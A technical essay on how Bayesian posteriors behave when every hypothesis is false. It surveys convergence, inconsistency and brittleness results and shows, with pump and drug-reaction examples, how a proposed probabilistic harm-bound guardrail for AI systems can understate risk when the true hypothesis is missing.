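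Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where the posterior goes in classes with a continuous parameter. Under certain conditions, it ends up confined to what Berk called the asymptotic carrier, the set of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence among those the prior allows. This set may have several members. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is right.

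Berk's results required strong restrictions on the likelihoods and the parameter space. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved convergence for much larger classes of models, including some with infinitely many parameters. The data must still be independent draws from one fixed distribution. At least one hypothesis must have a finite divergence from that distribution, which means it cannot rule out anything that really happens. Schwartz's two conditions must also hold with the pseudo-true hypothesis in place of the true one. The prior must put positive weight close to the pseudo-true hypothesis, and statistical tests must be able to separate that hypothesis from everything farther away.

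A further condition is that the ratio of the probability a hypothesis gives to an observation to the probability the pseudo-true hypothesis gives it must have a finite average under the real process. When the pseudo-true hypothesis is actually true, this average is at most 1, which gives the supermartingale used in the proof of the harm bound. When it is false, the average can exceed 1. For the leaking seal, the ratio of Sound to Worn is 1/3 after an alarm and 9/7 after a quiet run, so its average is $0.2 \times 1/3 + 0.8 \times 9/7 \approx 1.095$. The expected cumulative ratio therefore grows by about 10% per run, even though the cumulative ratio shrinks towards zero in almost every history, because it becomes enormous in a few unusually quiet ones.

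Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the average is at most 1 if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The countable classes used in the harm bounds cannot be convex, because even two different hypotheses have uncountably many mixtures. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) stress in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that the known theorems need substantially stronger conditions than their counterparts for correct models. They also report experiments with ordinary linear regression in which the posterior does not reach the pseudo-true hypothesis.

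### When two hypotheses are equally wrong

When two hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior may never settle on a division of its weight between them, as an example in Berk's 1966 paper showed. The same can happen with a fair coin if the class contains only the hypotheses that heads has a probability of 1/4 and that it has a probability of 3/4, with equal prior weights. Both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.14 per toss.

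Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three, so the log odds move up or down by $\ln 3$ with every toss. If there have been $d$ more heads than tails, the odds are $3^d$. With only five more heads than tails, the odds are 243 to 1, and 3/4 has a posterior weight of 99.6%.

The lead is a random walk with no preferred direction, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The chance that one of the hypotheses has more than 99% of the weight is 62% after 100 tosses, 96% after 10,000, and 99.6% after a million. Which hypothesis that is depends on luck. The walk changes sign infinitely often, so the posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other, with longer and longer stays at each extreme. Meanwhile, the proportion of heads approaches one half, which contradicts both hypotheses,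 but the posterior doesn't reflect this because Bayes' rule only compares them with each other.

Shalizi's *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) describes the same behaviour for measurements that come in equal numbers from two bell curves, centred at −1 and +1. The hypothesis class contains each curve separately but not their mixture. With equal prior weights, the first forecast is exactly right, but then the estimated centre moves erratically between −1 and +1 and is rarely near the real average of zero.

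Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties have the same effect for as long as the data are too few to separate the hypotheses. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, worked out how often the wrong one is ahead. Suppose that the log odds move towards the better of two hypotheses by $\mu$ per observation on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. When $n$ is large but the hypotheses are still hard to tell apart, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on the better one with a probability of about

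$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

and nearly all of it on the worse one otherwise. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. In a tie, $\mu$ is zero and the probability is one half.

Sound and Worn are nearly tied when the seal leaks, since $\mu$ is 0.019 and $\sigma$ is 0.54. After 1,000 runs, Worn has more than 99% of the weight in about 77% of histories, but Sound has more than 99% in about 10%. Two engineers with identical pumps and priors and 1,000 runs each could easily reach opposite conclusions, both with great confidence. Huggins and Miller report that biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees have run into this problem, as have researchers in neuroscience and economics.

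Their remedy is to draw many new datasets at random from the original one, calculate the posterior for each, and average the results. In an exact tie between two hypotheses, with new datasets of a suitable size, the averaged weight on each converges to one half. When one of the hypotheses is true, however, the averaged posterior is somewhat less confident in it. Giordano doubts that anyone can avoid such a loss entirely, because the factor of $n$ that exaggerates chance differences in a tie also lets the posterior detect arbitrarily small real ones.

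### A posterior of the wrong width

When the parameter is continuous and the pseudo-true value is unique, the posterior concentrates around that value, but its width may be wrong. If the model is correct and has finitely many parameters, then with enough data the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). Its spread matches the estimate's sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary if the whole study were repeated. A 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior, therefore contains the true value in about 95% of repetitions.

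Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior is close to a normal distribution even when the model is false. They require the log-likelihood to change smoothly with the parameter, the KL divergence to have a single minimum with positive curvature, and the prior density to be continuous and positive around that minimum. The posterior must also shrink towards that minimum at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, replaces the technical smoothness assumptions with the requirement that the log-likelihood and the log prior density are both concave, meaning they never curve upwards.

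The false model's posterior is centred correctly, on an estimate that converges to the pseudo-true value $\theta^*$. The trouble lies in two variances that agree only by coincidence unless the model is correct. For a single parameter they are

$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{nV}, \qquad \text{sampling variance of the estimate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{V}\cdot J\cdot\frac{1}{V}$$

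$V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence at $\theta^*$, so it measures how quickly predictions get worse as the parameter moves away from its best value. $J$ is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood at $\theta^*$, which measures how strongly individual observations pull the estimate up or down. With several parameters, $V$ and $J$ are matrices. $V$ is called the Hessian, and the sampling variance is called the sandwich covariance because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $J$ equals $V$ and the sandwich reduces to $V^{-1}$. If the model is false, the posterior variance is still $V^{-1}$, because the posterior is computed from the model's noise level, while the estimate varies with the noise in the real data.

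Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with measurements that the model assumes to be normal with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, then $V = 1$ and $J = 4$. With 100 measurements and a flat prior, the 95% credible interval extends 0.196 to either side of the sample average, whose real standard error is 0.2. The interval therefore contains the pseudo-true value in only 67% of repetitions. This coverage falls to 49% if the real standard deviation is 3 and rises above 99.9% if it is 0.5, so the interval can be too narrow or too wide. More data doesn't correct the coverage. With a real standard deviation of 2 and 10,000 measurements, the interval and the standard error are both ten times smaller, and the coverage is still 67%.

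According to Bochkina's review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), the sandwich covariance is also the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator of the pseudo-true value can achieve when the real process is unknown. A narrower posterior implies more precision than such an estimator could get from the data.

In this example the pseudo-true value is useful because it is the real mean of the measurements. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper has a similar result for regression, where a model that wrongly assumes normal errors can still find the correct curve. Other features of the pseudo-true hypothesis may be false. Shalizi's blog post fits a normal distribution with a variance of 1 to the data from the two bell curves, although the variance of that data is 2. The posterior concentrates on a mean of 0, which is correct, but puts all its weight on a variance of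 1.

The most recent survey, Jewson's *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), confirms that statisticians still understand the ordinary posterior as centred on the pseudo-true value, with a width that sampling theory does not support. Jewson considers a false likelihood more troublesome than a bad prior in models with finitely many parameters, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate and the effect of a false model generally does not. Jewson describes research on corrections as new and fast-moving.

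### Dependent data

All these theorems assume independent observations, or in the 2012 paper something that behaves similarly in large samples. An AI system that acts in the world gets data in which each observation can depend on everything before it. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges even then, with every hypothesis false. The KL divergence per observation gives way to a divergence rate, which compares whole histories and divides by their length:

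$$h(\theta) = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t}\, E_0\left[\ln\frac{P_0(z_{1:t})}{P_\theta(z_{1:t})}\right]$$

For independent data this is the ordinary KL divergence.

The main assumption about the world is that each hypothesis's log-likelihood per observation, measured relative to the real process, converges as the history gets longer. Shalizi finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed otherwise, since past performance would then be no guide to the future. The prior must also put some weight on hypotheses with a finite divergence rate.

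The remaining conditions limit how much prior weight can go to hypotheses whose averages settle slowly. They are needed because a large class may contain, for every possible history, a hypothesis that this history will repeat forever. Such a hypothesis gives the data so far a probability of 1 and usually fails soon afterwards, but by then another one fits the longer history perfectly. Unless the prior weight on these hypotheses is small enough, they can dominate the posterior at every moment. The limit depends on how wrong the best hypotheses are, so a designer cannot tell from the prior alone whether the conditions hold. Shalizi calls one of them "frankly annoying" to verify.

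If the conditions hold, the posterior weight goes to zero on any set of hypotheses whose divergence rates all exceed the lowest rate in the class by some fixed margin. The forecasts of the next observation also get close to the real probabilities, and the squared Hellinger distance between them (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is eventually no larger than that lowest rate. The sequential harm bound doesn't need this stability, because its proof never averages over time, but it does require one of the hypotheses to be true.

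Shalizi's main example is a device that emits zeros and ones, with the ones always in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, which forecast the next digit from the last $k$ digits, for every finite $k$, and never give any digit a probability of zero. All of them are false, because within a long block of ones, the last $k$ digits are the same whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and the block can stop only when that number is even.

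Chains with a longer memory come closer to the truth. Their divergence rate can be arbitrarily small but never zero, so there is no pseudo-true hypothesis. The posterior keeps moving towards longer memories, and its weight on any given chain goes to zero, yet its forecasts converge to the real probabilities. The device can never produce a single one between two zeros, but every hypothesis gives the sequence 010 a positive probability, so the posterior is always wrong about whether that sequence can occur. Some non-Bayesian methods can answer this question correctly.

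### An average over the data

KL divergence is an average over what the real process produces, so a hypothesis can be very close to the truth by this measure and still be badly wrong about rare events. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the pseudo-true hypothesis often matters only if it also happens to be good at the task at hand. In Shalizi's example of the two bell curves, the pseudo-true hypothesis gets the mean right, but a measurement above 4 is about 21 times as likely in reality as under that hypothesis.

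The penalty for an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave it. This penalty has no upper limit, so a few outliers can shift the pseudo-true value considerably, as Jewson points out. But if a hypothesis makes a rare event much too improbable, without ruling it out, its average penalty rises very little because the event seldom occurs.

Suppose the pump with the leaking seal also has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous pressure surge on each run, independently of the alarms. Hypothesis A has the correct alarm rate of 20% but puts the chance of a surge at one in a billion. Hypothesis B has the correct chance of a surge but an alarm rate of 21%. The divergence per run is about 0.000006 for A and 0.0003 for B, so A is about fifty times closer to the truth, even though it underestimates the chance of a surge, and therefore the expected harm from surges,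 by a factor of a thousand.

If these are the only two hypotheses and they start with equal weights, the odds in favour of A reach a million to one after about 46,000 runs on average. The chance of at least one surge in that many runs is under 5%. A surge divides the odds in favour of A by a thousand, and restoring them takes about 23,000 further runs without a surge, on average.

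## Can Bayesian inference miss even the best hypothesis it has?

With three false hypotheses about a pump, the posterior eventually settles on the pseudo-true one. With infinitely many hypotheses it may never get there. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, constructed a learning problem in which one hypothesis is clearly the best and may start with almost all the prior weight, yet its posterior weight tends to zero as data accumulate. Statisticians call this inconsistency. (MDL, or minimum description length, is a related method that picks the hypothesis allowing the shortest description of the data. It fails in the same way.)

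### Infinitely many chances to be lucky

The task is to predict a yes-or-no label from an infinite list of yes-or-no features. Each classifier, or prediction rule, repeats one of the features. Classifier 0 is the good one and is wrong in 20% of cases, at random. Classifiers 1, 2, 3 and so on are all equally bad. Suppose that 40% of cases are easy and all the bad classifiers get them right. On the other 60%, which are hard, each bad classifier guesses independently of the rest, so it is wrong in 30% of cases overall.

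Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so Grünwald and Langford pair each classifier with an error rate $\theta$. Each pair is the hypothesis that the classifier is wrong with probability $\theta$, whatever the features are. The pseudo-true hypothesis is classifier 0 with an error rate of 20%. Its error rate is correct, but the hypothesis is false because it leaves out information in the other features. If all the bad classifiers agree, the case is easy and their answer is correct.

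The prior weight of classifier $k$ falls roughly as $1/k$, but slightly faster so that the weights have a finite sum. A prior based on description length can behave like this, because an efficient code for the number $k$ needs only a little more than $\log_2 k$ bits.

After 1,000 cases, about 600 of them hard, the chance that a particular bad classifier has guessed every hard case correctly is $2^{-600}$, so about one of the first $2^{600}$ bad classifiers has made no mistakes. Its prior weight is around $2^{-600}$, and with an error rate near zero it gives the observed labels a probability close to 1. Classifier 0 has made about 200 mistakes, so even with the best error rate it gives the labels a probability of only $0.2^{200} \times 0.8^{800} \approx 2^{-722}$. Its posterior weight is therefore smaller than the lucky classifier's by a factor of about $2^{122}$, or $5 \times 10^{36}$. Smaller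 corrections to the two weights hardly change this.

Like all the bad classifiers, the lucky one will be wrong in 30% of new cases, so its weight soon collapses. In the long run, every bad classifier loses to classifier 0. But by the time one has lost, another further down the list has a perfect record on the longer history. The posterior therefore keeps moving from one bad classifier to the next and never reaches classifier 0.

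If the good classifier has an error rate of $\mu$ and the bad ones have an error rate of $\mu'$, the same calculation shows that the lucky classifier wins whenever

$$2\mu' < H(\mu), \qquad \text{where } H(\mu) = \mu \log_2\frac{1}{\mu} + (1-\mu)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mu}$$

The left side is the lucky classifier's penalty in prior weight, and the right side is classifier 0's loss in likelihood, both in bits per case. For $\mu = 0.2$, $H(\mu)$ is 0.72, so $\mu'$ can be almost 0.36. Someone who always follows the most probable classifier would then be wrong in almost 36% of cases instead of 20%, and this gap of 16 percentage points is the largest the construction allows. When the number of cases $m$ is large, the error rate is this high with a probability of at least $1 - 3e^{-2\sqrt{m}}$.

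A Bayesian would normally classify by a vote of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of following the most probable one. For this vote, Grünwald and Langford proved a smaller gap, using a modified version of the problem in which the error rate can stay at almost 26% when the best classifier's is 20%. They suspect that the larger gap is possible for the vote too. The 2004 conference version, *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, had already stated that larger gap for the vote but left out the details of that step. The vote's long-run error rate cannot exceed $H(\mu)$, which is about 8% if the best classifier is wrong in 1% of cases.

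### How special is the construction?

Grünwald and Langford show that the failure can occur even when the best hypothesis's KL divergence from the real process is arbitrarily small. Unlike in Diaconis and Freedman's example, the failure does not depend on an unlucky prior weight. It can occur even if the best classifier is drawn at random according to the prior, so that the prior is, in this sense, objectively correct.

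The argument depends on the tail of the prior. If the weights fall as $1/k^2$, the prior's penalty on hypotheses that fit the data by luck is twice as many bits, and the argument no longer works when the best hypothesis has an error rate of 20%. It still works for smaller error rates. For example, if the best hypothesis has an error rate of 1%, Bayesian inference can have an error rate of 2%.

The data contain enough information to find the good classifier, because another rule does find it. This rule, which minimises what is called the Occam's razor bound, adds a penalty to each classifier's observed error rate and picks the lowest total:

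$$\text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c)) + \ln m}{2m}}$$

where $P(c)$ is the classifier's prior weight. In the example with 1,000 cases, the lucky classifier has an observed error rate of zero but a penalty of about 0.46. If classifier 0 has a prior weight of one half, its total is about $0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26$, so it wins. With enough data, the rule's error rate gets as close as one likes to the best in the class, whatever the real process is.

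Grünwald and Langford asked three Bayesians whether they would set up the problem this way, and all three said they would turn the classifiers into probabilities in the same manner. This is thin evidence, and Grünwald and Langford concede that statisticians mostly use this conversion for classifiers that output a number, such as neural networks, rather than a plain yes or no. Bayesian treatments of decision trees usually allow a different error rate in each branch, which avoids the problem but makes the class much larger.

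### An experiment with points that are too easy

Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behaviour in linear regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics. Each of their hypotheses predicts a number $Y$ as a weighted sum of some inputs, plus normally distributed noise whose variance doesn't depend on the inputs. The hypotheses are grouped into 51 models. The smallest uses no inputs, the next uses the first input, and so on up to the first 50. The prior gives somewhat less weight to larger models, but equal weights gave indistinguishable results.

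In reality, $Y$ is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. In a control experiment, the noise has a variance of 1/40 at every point, so the class contains the truth. In the main experiment, a fair coin toss decides whether each point is easy, with $Y$ and all the inputs equal to zero, or has random inputs and a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance is again 1/40. The pseudo-true hypothesis has this variance and the correct input weights, and is wrong only in assuming that the variance is the same at every point.

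The easy points lie exactly where the correct formula puts them, so they look harmless. The posterior concentrates on the right model and predicts well in the control experiment, but in the main experiment it shifts to models with more and more inputs as the data accumulate. In the 2014 version of the study, which describes the results at greater length, Grünwald and van Ommen report an average squared error about three times that of the pseudo-true hypothesis (roughly 0.075 instead of 0.025) until there are about 100 points. Always predicting zero would have given an average squared error of 0.045. The posterior is also overconfident, meaning that the errors it predicts are smaller than the actual ones.

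The posterior moves to larger models because each hypothesis uses the same noise variance for every point. The pseudo-true hypothesis has a variance of 0.025 to account for the noisy half of the data, which is far too large for the easy half. A hypothesis with a variance of 0.0025 gives each easy point a log-density that is higher by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 \approx 1.15$, or almost 58 over 50 easy points. With such a small variance, it must also pass close to the noisy points to avoid a large loss there. This is possible with enough inputs, since fifty adjustable weights can fit about 50 noisy points very closely. The gain at the easy points then outweighs the penalty that Bayes' rule normally imposes on needless complexity.

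The posterior recovers with much more data, but considerably later with 100 inputs than with 50. In the control experiment, the additional inputs make no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence that with infinitely many inputs the posterior would never recover, though they have no proof. Even if it always recovered, a posterior that is worse than a constant guess for the first 100 points would be a serious problem for anyone with only 100 points.

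Grünwald and van Ommen repeated the experiment in many forms. Polynomials and trigonometric functions of a single input gave essentially the same result as 50 separate inputs. A single model that always uses all 50 inputs also did badly at first and recovered slowly. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points had a little noise of their own or lay somewhere other than zero. One standard prior from the regression literature worked quite well until they increased the proportion of easy points. Several non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model, including some forms of cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data. A posterior that learns more slowly, at a rate chosen by a method called SafeBayes, did much better.

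### Hypercompression

The failure is surprising because a guarantee about log-loss seems to exclude it. The log-loss of a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability, or density, it gave to what happened. A Bayesian forecast is a mixture of all the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by the current posterior. In a countable class, the total probability the mixture gives to the data is the sum of $P(i)P_i(z_{1:n})$ over all hypotheses $i$. Because the terms are positive, the sum is at least as large as any one of them, so the mixture's cumulative log-loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $\ln(1/P(i))$. This is true for any data, whether or not the class contains the truth. A similar result holds for the regression models, with an excess that grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

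If a single regression hypothesis has a log-loss close to the best possible, its squared error is also close to the best possible. This holds only for individual hypotheses. The Bayesian forecast is a mixture of hypotheses, so a log-loss close to the best possible does not guarantee that its squared error is small.

In the experiment with easy points, many large models fit the data about equally well. They nearly agree when the inputs are zero, because half the data is there, and disagree everywhere else. The mixture's predictions are therefore precise at the easy points and vague elsewhere, much like the real process. No single hypothesis with constant noise can do this, so the mixture has a lower log-loss than the pseudo-true hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log-loss means that one can store the data in fewer bits. But the squared error is determined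 by the mixture's central prediction, which is an average of many overfitted formulas.

After about 90 points, the mixture was ahead of the pseudo-true hypothesis by at least 30 units of log-loss. If the pseudo-true hypothesis were true, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of this would be less than $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion. The posterior weight of a hypothesis is its prior weight times the ratio of its likelihood to that of the mixture, so being 30 units behind the mixture means that its weight has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. This result is closely related to the sequential harm bound, and the first steps in the proof of that bound show that a true hypothesis almost never loses this much weight, although the pseudo-true hypothesis, which is the best of the false ones, did so in the experiment.

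Hypercompression can occur only if some mixture of hypotheses is closer to the real process than the best single hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "bad" misspecification, and every other kind benign. The pump with the leaking seal is a bad case by this definition. But with only three hypotheses, the mixture loses its advantage as soon as the weight settles on one of them, while a very large class always has new hypotheses to mix.

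Adding all the mixtures to the class makes it convex and the misspecification benign, which might avoid the problem, but it can also make classification worse, as Grünwald and Langford show with three classifiers. In each case, one of the three, chosen at random, is certain to be right. The other two share a single coin toss, so they are either both right or both wrong. Each classifier is therefore wrong in one third of cases. The best mixture weights the three equally. When they all agree, it correctly gives their answer probability 1. When they disagree, it gives probability 2/3 to the majority's answer, which is always wrong. The mixture is therefore wrong in half of all cases, even though its log-loss is 0.79 bits per case, compared with 0.92 for the best single classifier. A posterior that converged on this mixture would have found the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence, but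 classifying with it would be no more accurate than tossing a coin.

### Does convergence carry over to the nearest hypotheses?

The harm bound for independent data depends on a proposition that the posterior weight of the true hypothesis tends to 1. Bengio and colleagues remark that one can adapt this proposition to a class that does not contain the true hypothesis by using the set of hypotheses in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth instead. The posterior weight of that set should then tend to 1, and from some point on the most probable hypothesis should belong to it.

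This is correct for a finite class if at least one hypothesis has finite divergence. Each rival's odds tend to zero, so the sum of finitely many of them does too. Because the remark refers to a set, it also covers ties like the one in the fair coin example.

But the proposition is about countable classes, which may be infinite, and for those the remark is false as stated. Grünwald and Langford's problem is a counterexample. Its data are independent, and the class is countable if the error rates are restricted to fractions below one half, which their theorem allows. (The endless list of features is no obstacle, since it can be treated as the binary digits of a single real number.) Exactly one hypothesis has the smallest divergence, classifier 0 with an error rate of 1/5, and it has positive prior weight. Yet its posterior weight tends to 0 instead of 1, and the most probable hypothesis is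 always one of the bad ones.

The argument for finite classes fails here because, at any moment, the odds of infinitely many rivals have not yet begun to shrink. When the truth is in the class, the supermartingale property limits how much the rivals can gain in total by fitting the data by chance. That limit is missing here, as it was with the leaking seal. For a bad classifier with an assumed error rate of zero, the expected ratio of its likelihood to that of the pseudo-true hypothesis grows by 40% with every case.

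The remark therefore needs another condition for infinite classes. According to Grünwald and Langford, existing proofs of convergence usually assume that the class is either convex or simple. A class of classifiers is simple in this sense if its VC dimension is finite, meaning that there is a limit to how many cases it can label in every possible way. The class in the counterexample has no such limit, because whatever labels the hard cases have, some classifier in the class matches them. The harm bounds use countable classes, which are not convex, so only the simplicity condition could apply to them.

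A real guardrail could hold only a finite list of hypotheses, so the remark would eventually be right for it, but that may take a long time. Grünwald and Langford's analysis implies that with $n$ classifiers, Bayesian inference can do worse than the rule with the penalty while there are fewer than $\log_2 n$ cases. For a list of every hypothesis that fits into 1,000 bits, that is about the first thousand cases. The delay grows with description length, so it is longest for the broad classes a designer would choose in the hope of including the truth.

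### Brittleness

Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan proved in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015) that, for continuous data, an arbitrarily small change to the hypotheses can produce almost any posterior conclusion. Two people whose models are nearly identical in total variation distance could therefore see the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

A pressure gauge illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose that the gauge shows 3.14159265 bar, and that under every hypothesis the probability of a reading in a tiny interval around that value is below one in a million. If we change every hypothesis except Cracked so that readings in this interval become impossible, and move the missing probability elsewhere, no event's probability changes by more than one in a million. But after the reading, Cracked has a posterior weight of 1. If we had left Sound unchanged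 instead, Sound would have that weight.

One reply is that this depends on how one measures closeness. The altered hypotheses rule out something that the originals allow, so the KL divergence from the originals to the altered versions is infinite. If every probability must stay within 1% of its original value, a single reading can change the odds between two hypotheses by only about 2%. But these changes multiply, so after 1,000 readings the odds could be off by a factor of almost 500 million.

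The precision of the data also matters. If the gauge shows only whole bars and every possible reading has a probability of at least 1%, a change of one in a million can alter the likelihood of a reading by at most one part in 10,000. Owhadi and his co-authors note that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but that continuous systems remain brittle even when divided into discrete steps, if the steps are fine enough.

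Brittleness is also a worst-case result, since the person who alters the hypotheses has to know which data to target. An engineer who makes an innocent mistake in a model is unlikely to delete exactly the reading that turns up next. The failures that Grünwald and his colleagues describe don't require such a coincidence, because they occur for almost any data the process produces, without anyone tampering with the hypotheses.

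### How often does this happen with real data?

Nobody seems to have measured how common these failures are. In 2014, Grünwald and van Ommen wrote that their example mainly showed what could happen in principle, and that whether anything similar occurs in real-world data needed further study. They described their choice of data as "evil". In 2017, they cited Rianne de Heide's finding that SafeBayes predicted substantially better than ordinary Bayesian inference on several real data sets, and concluded that the problem is more than a curiosity. Those results show that slower learning sometimes helps in practice, but it can help for reasons other than these failures. In one of the 2014 control experiments, SafeBayes did better than ordinary Bayes even though the model was correct, because the prior implied much larger effects than the real ones.

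## What does the harm bound say once the true hypothesis is missing?

A harm bound can be far too low even when the posterior behaves exactly as the convergence theorems predict. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug that causes a severe reaction in 50% of patients with a rare gene variant and in 1% of other patients. One patient in a hundred carries the variant, and every patient's file records whether they do. The system has four hypotheses with equal prior weights. Under each one, all patients have the same reaction rate: 1%, 2%, 5% or 50%. All four are false because the true rate depends on the variant.

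The average reaction rate is $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.0149$. Since the hypotheses ignore the variant, their long-run fit depends only on this average. The 2% hypothesis has the smallest KL divergence, so it is the pseudo-true one. The table shows how much log-odds each rival loses to the 2% hypothesis per patient, and how long it stays in the plausible set on average if $\alpha$ is one in a million.

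| Assumed rate | Log-odds lost to the 2% hypothesis per patient | Leaves the plausible set after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00033 | about 42,000 patients |
| 5% | 0.017 | about 780 patients |
| 50% | 0.61 | about 20 patients |

Only the 50% hypothesis is right about carriers, and it is usually excluded before the first carrier arrives. After 1,000 patients, the 5% hypothesis has also been excluded in about 83% of histories, which leaves a bound of 2% for every patient. That is twice the true probability for an ordinary patient but only 1/25 of the true probability for a carrier. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would approve the drug for every carrier, and half of them would have a severe reaction.

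More data strengthens this conclusion. To keep the 50% hypothesis in the set, a designer would need an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-267}$ after 1,000 patients and about $10^{-2671}$ after 10,000. Any fixed $\alpha$ therefore eventually becomes too large to keep that hypothesis, and a lower learning rate would only delay this. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that the pseudo-true value may be neither meaningful nor desirable, and here it is a reaction rate that no patient has.

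### Where the proof breaks

The proof of the sequential bound first shows that the true hypothesis probably stays in the plausible set, then uses the fact that this hypothesis gives the true probability of harm. Both steps fail if the pseudo-true hypothesis replaces the true one.

The first part follows the inverse posterior weight $W_t$ of a chosen hypothesis $i$. If the data come from a process $P_0$, its expected next value is

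$$E_0[W_{t+1}] = W_t \sum_z \frac{P_0(z)}{P_i(z)} \sum_j P(j \mid z_{1:t})\,P_j(z)$$

If hypothesis $i$ is true, the fraction equals 1 for every possible outcome, so the sum is at most 1. For the 2% hypothesis, the fraction is $0.0149/0.02 = 0.745$ for a reaction and $0.9851/0.98 \approx 1.005$ for no reaction. The sum then depends on the system's overall forecast and exceeds 1 whenever that forecast is below 2%. At the start, the forecast is 14.5% and the expected value of $W$ falls from 4 to 3.87, so the inequality happens to hold. Once the 5% and 50% hypotheses have lost nearly all their weight, the forecast lies between 1% and 2%, and $W$ rises on average with every patient.

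The 1% hypothesis is responsible for the rise. The expected ratio of its likelihood to that of the 2% hypothesis is

$$0.0149 \times \frac{0.01}{0.02} + 0.9851 \times \frac{0.99}{0.98} \approx 1.0026$$

per patient. It would be exactly 1 if the 2% hypothesis were true. The excess looks negligible, but it compounds to a factor of about 13 over 1,000 patients and 200 billion over 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues derive the sequential bound from Proposition 4.4. If every patient really had a 2% chance of a reaction, that proposition would limit the chance that the 2% hypothesis ever leaves the plausible set to one in 250,000. In the example, the chance is about 28%, because the likelihood ratio raised to the power 0.092 has a constant expected value, so the ratio reaches a million with a probability of about $10^{-6 \times 0.092} \approx 0.28$. While the 2% hypothesis is out of the set, the bound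 is 1%, so it does not reliably cover even the pseudo-true hypothesis's probability of harm.

The bound for independent data is affected sooner. It uses the 1% hypothesis whenever that hypothesis has more than twice the weight of the 2% one, which happens in about 37% of histories after 1,000 patients. When two hypotheses tie exactly, as in the fair coin example, the posterior never settles on either, so if they give different probabilities of harm, the bound keeps switching between those probabilities.

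### A guarantee about the average

In this example, we can easily repair the first part of the proof by adding a fifth hypothesis with a reaction rate of exactly 1.49% and giving all five equal weights. The new hypothesis is pseudo-true, and the expected likelihood ratio of any other constant rate to it is exactly 1. (This is a simple case of Kleijn and van der Vaart's result for convex classes, since a mixture of constant rates is another constant rate.) The supermartingale argument now works, so if $\alpha$ is below $\delta/5$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound never falls below 1.49%.

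When the true hypothesis is missing, the most one can expect from the theorem is a bound on the probability of harm under the pseudo-true hypothesis. For carriers, the repair makes this bound less accurate. With enough data it settles at 1.49%, which is 34 times too low, compared with 25 times before the repair.

A guarantee about the average still has some uses, which *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) describes precisely. In one example, a decision-maker knows that an event has an overall probability of 90% and suspects that it depends on a second variable, but doesn't know how. If they ignore the variable and always forecast 90%, their expected loss is exactly what the forecast implies, even though the forecast may be wrong for every value of the variable. This stops being true if the stakes depend on the variable, for instance because someone offers different bets for different values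 of it.

A hospital could likewise use the 1.49% forecast to plan how many beds it needs for patients with reactions, but not to decide who should get the drug. A guardrail has to make the second kind of decision, because it judges each action in its own context. Grünwald points out that Bayesian inference has no mechanism for distinguishing the two uses, so an answer can be computed from the posterior for either one.

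### Adding the true hypothesis

The correct hypothesis is that 1% of ordinary patients and 50% of carriers have a reaction. If we add it to the original four with a prior weight of one in a million, the 2% hypothesis starts with about 250,000 times its weight. The correct hypothesis gains an average of 0.0158 in log-odds per patient over the 2% hypothesis. Since $\ln 250{,}000 \approx 12.4$, it needs about 790 patients to catch up. This number varies a lot between histories because about 80% of the gain comes from carriers, and 790 patients include only about eight carriers.

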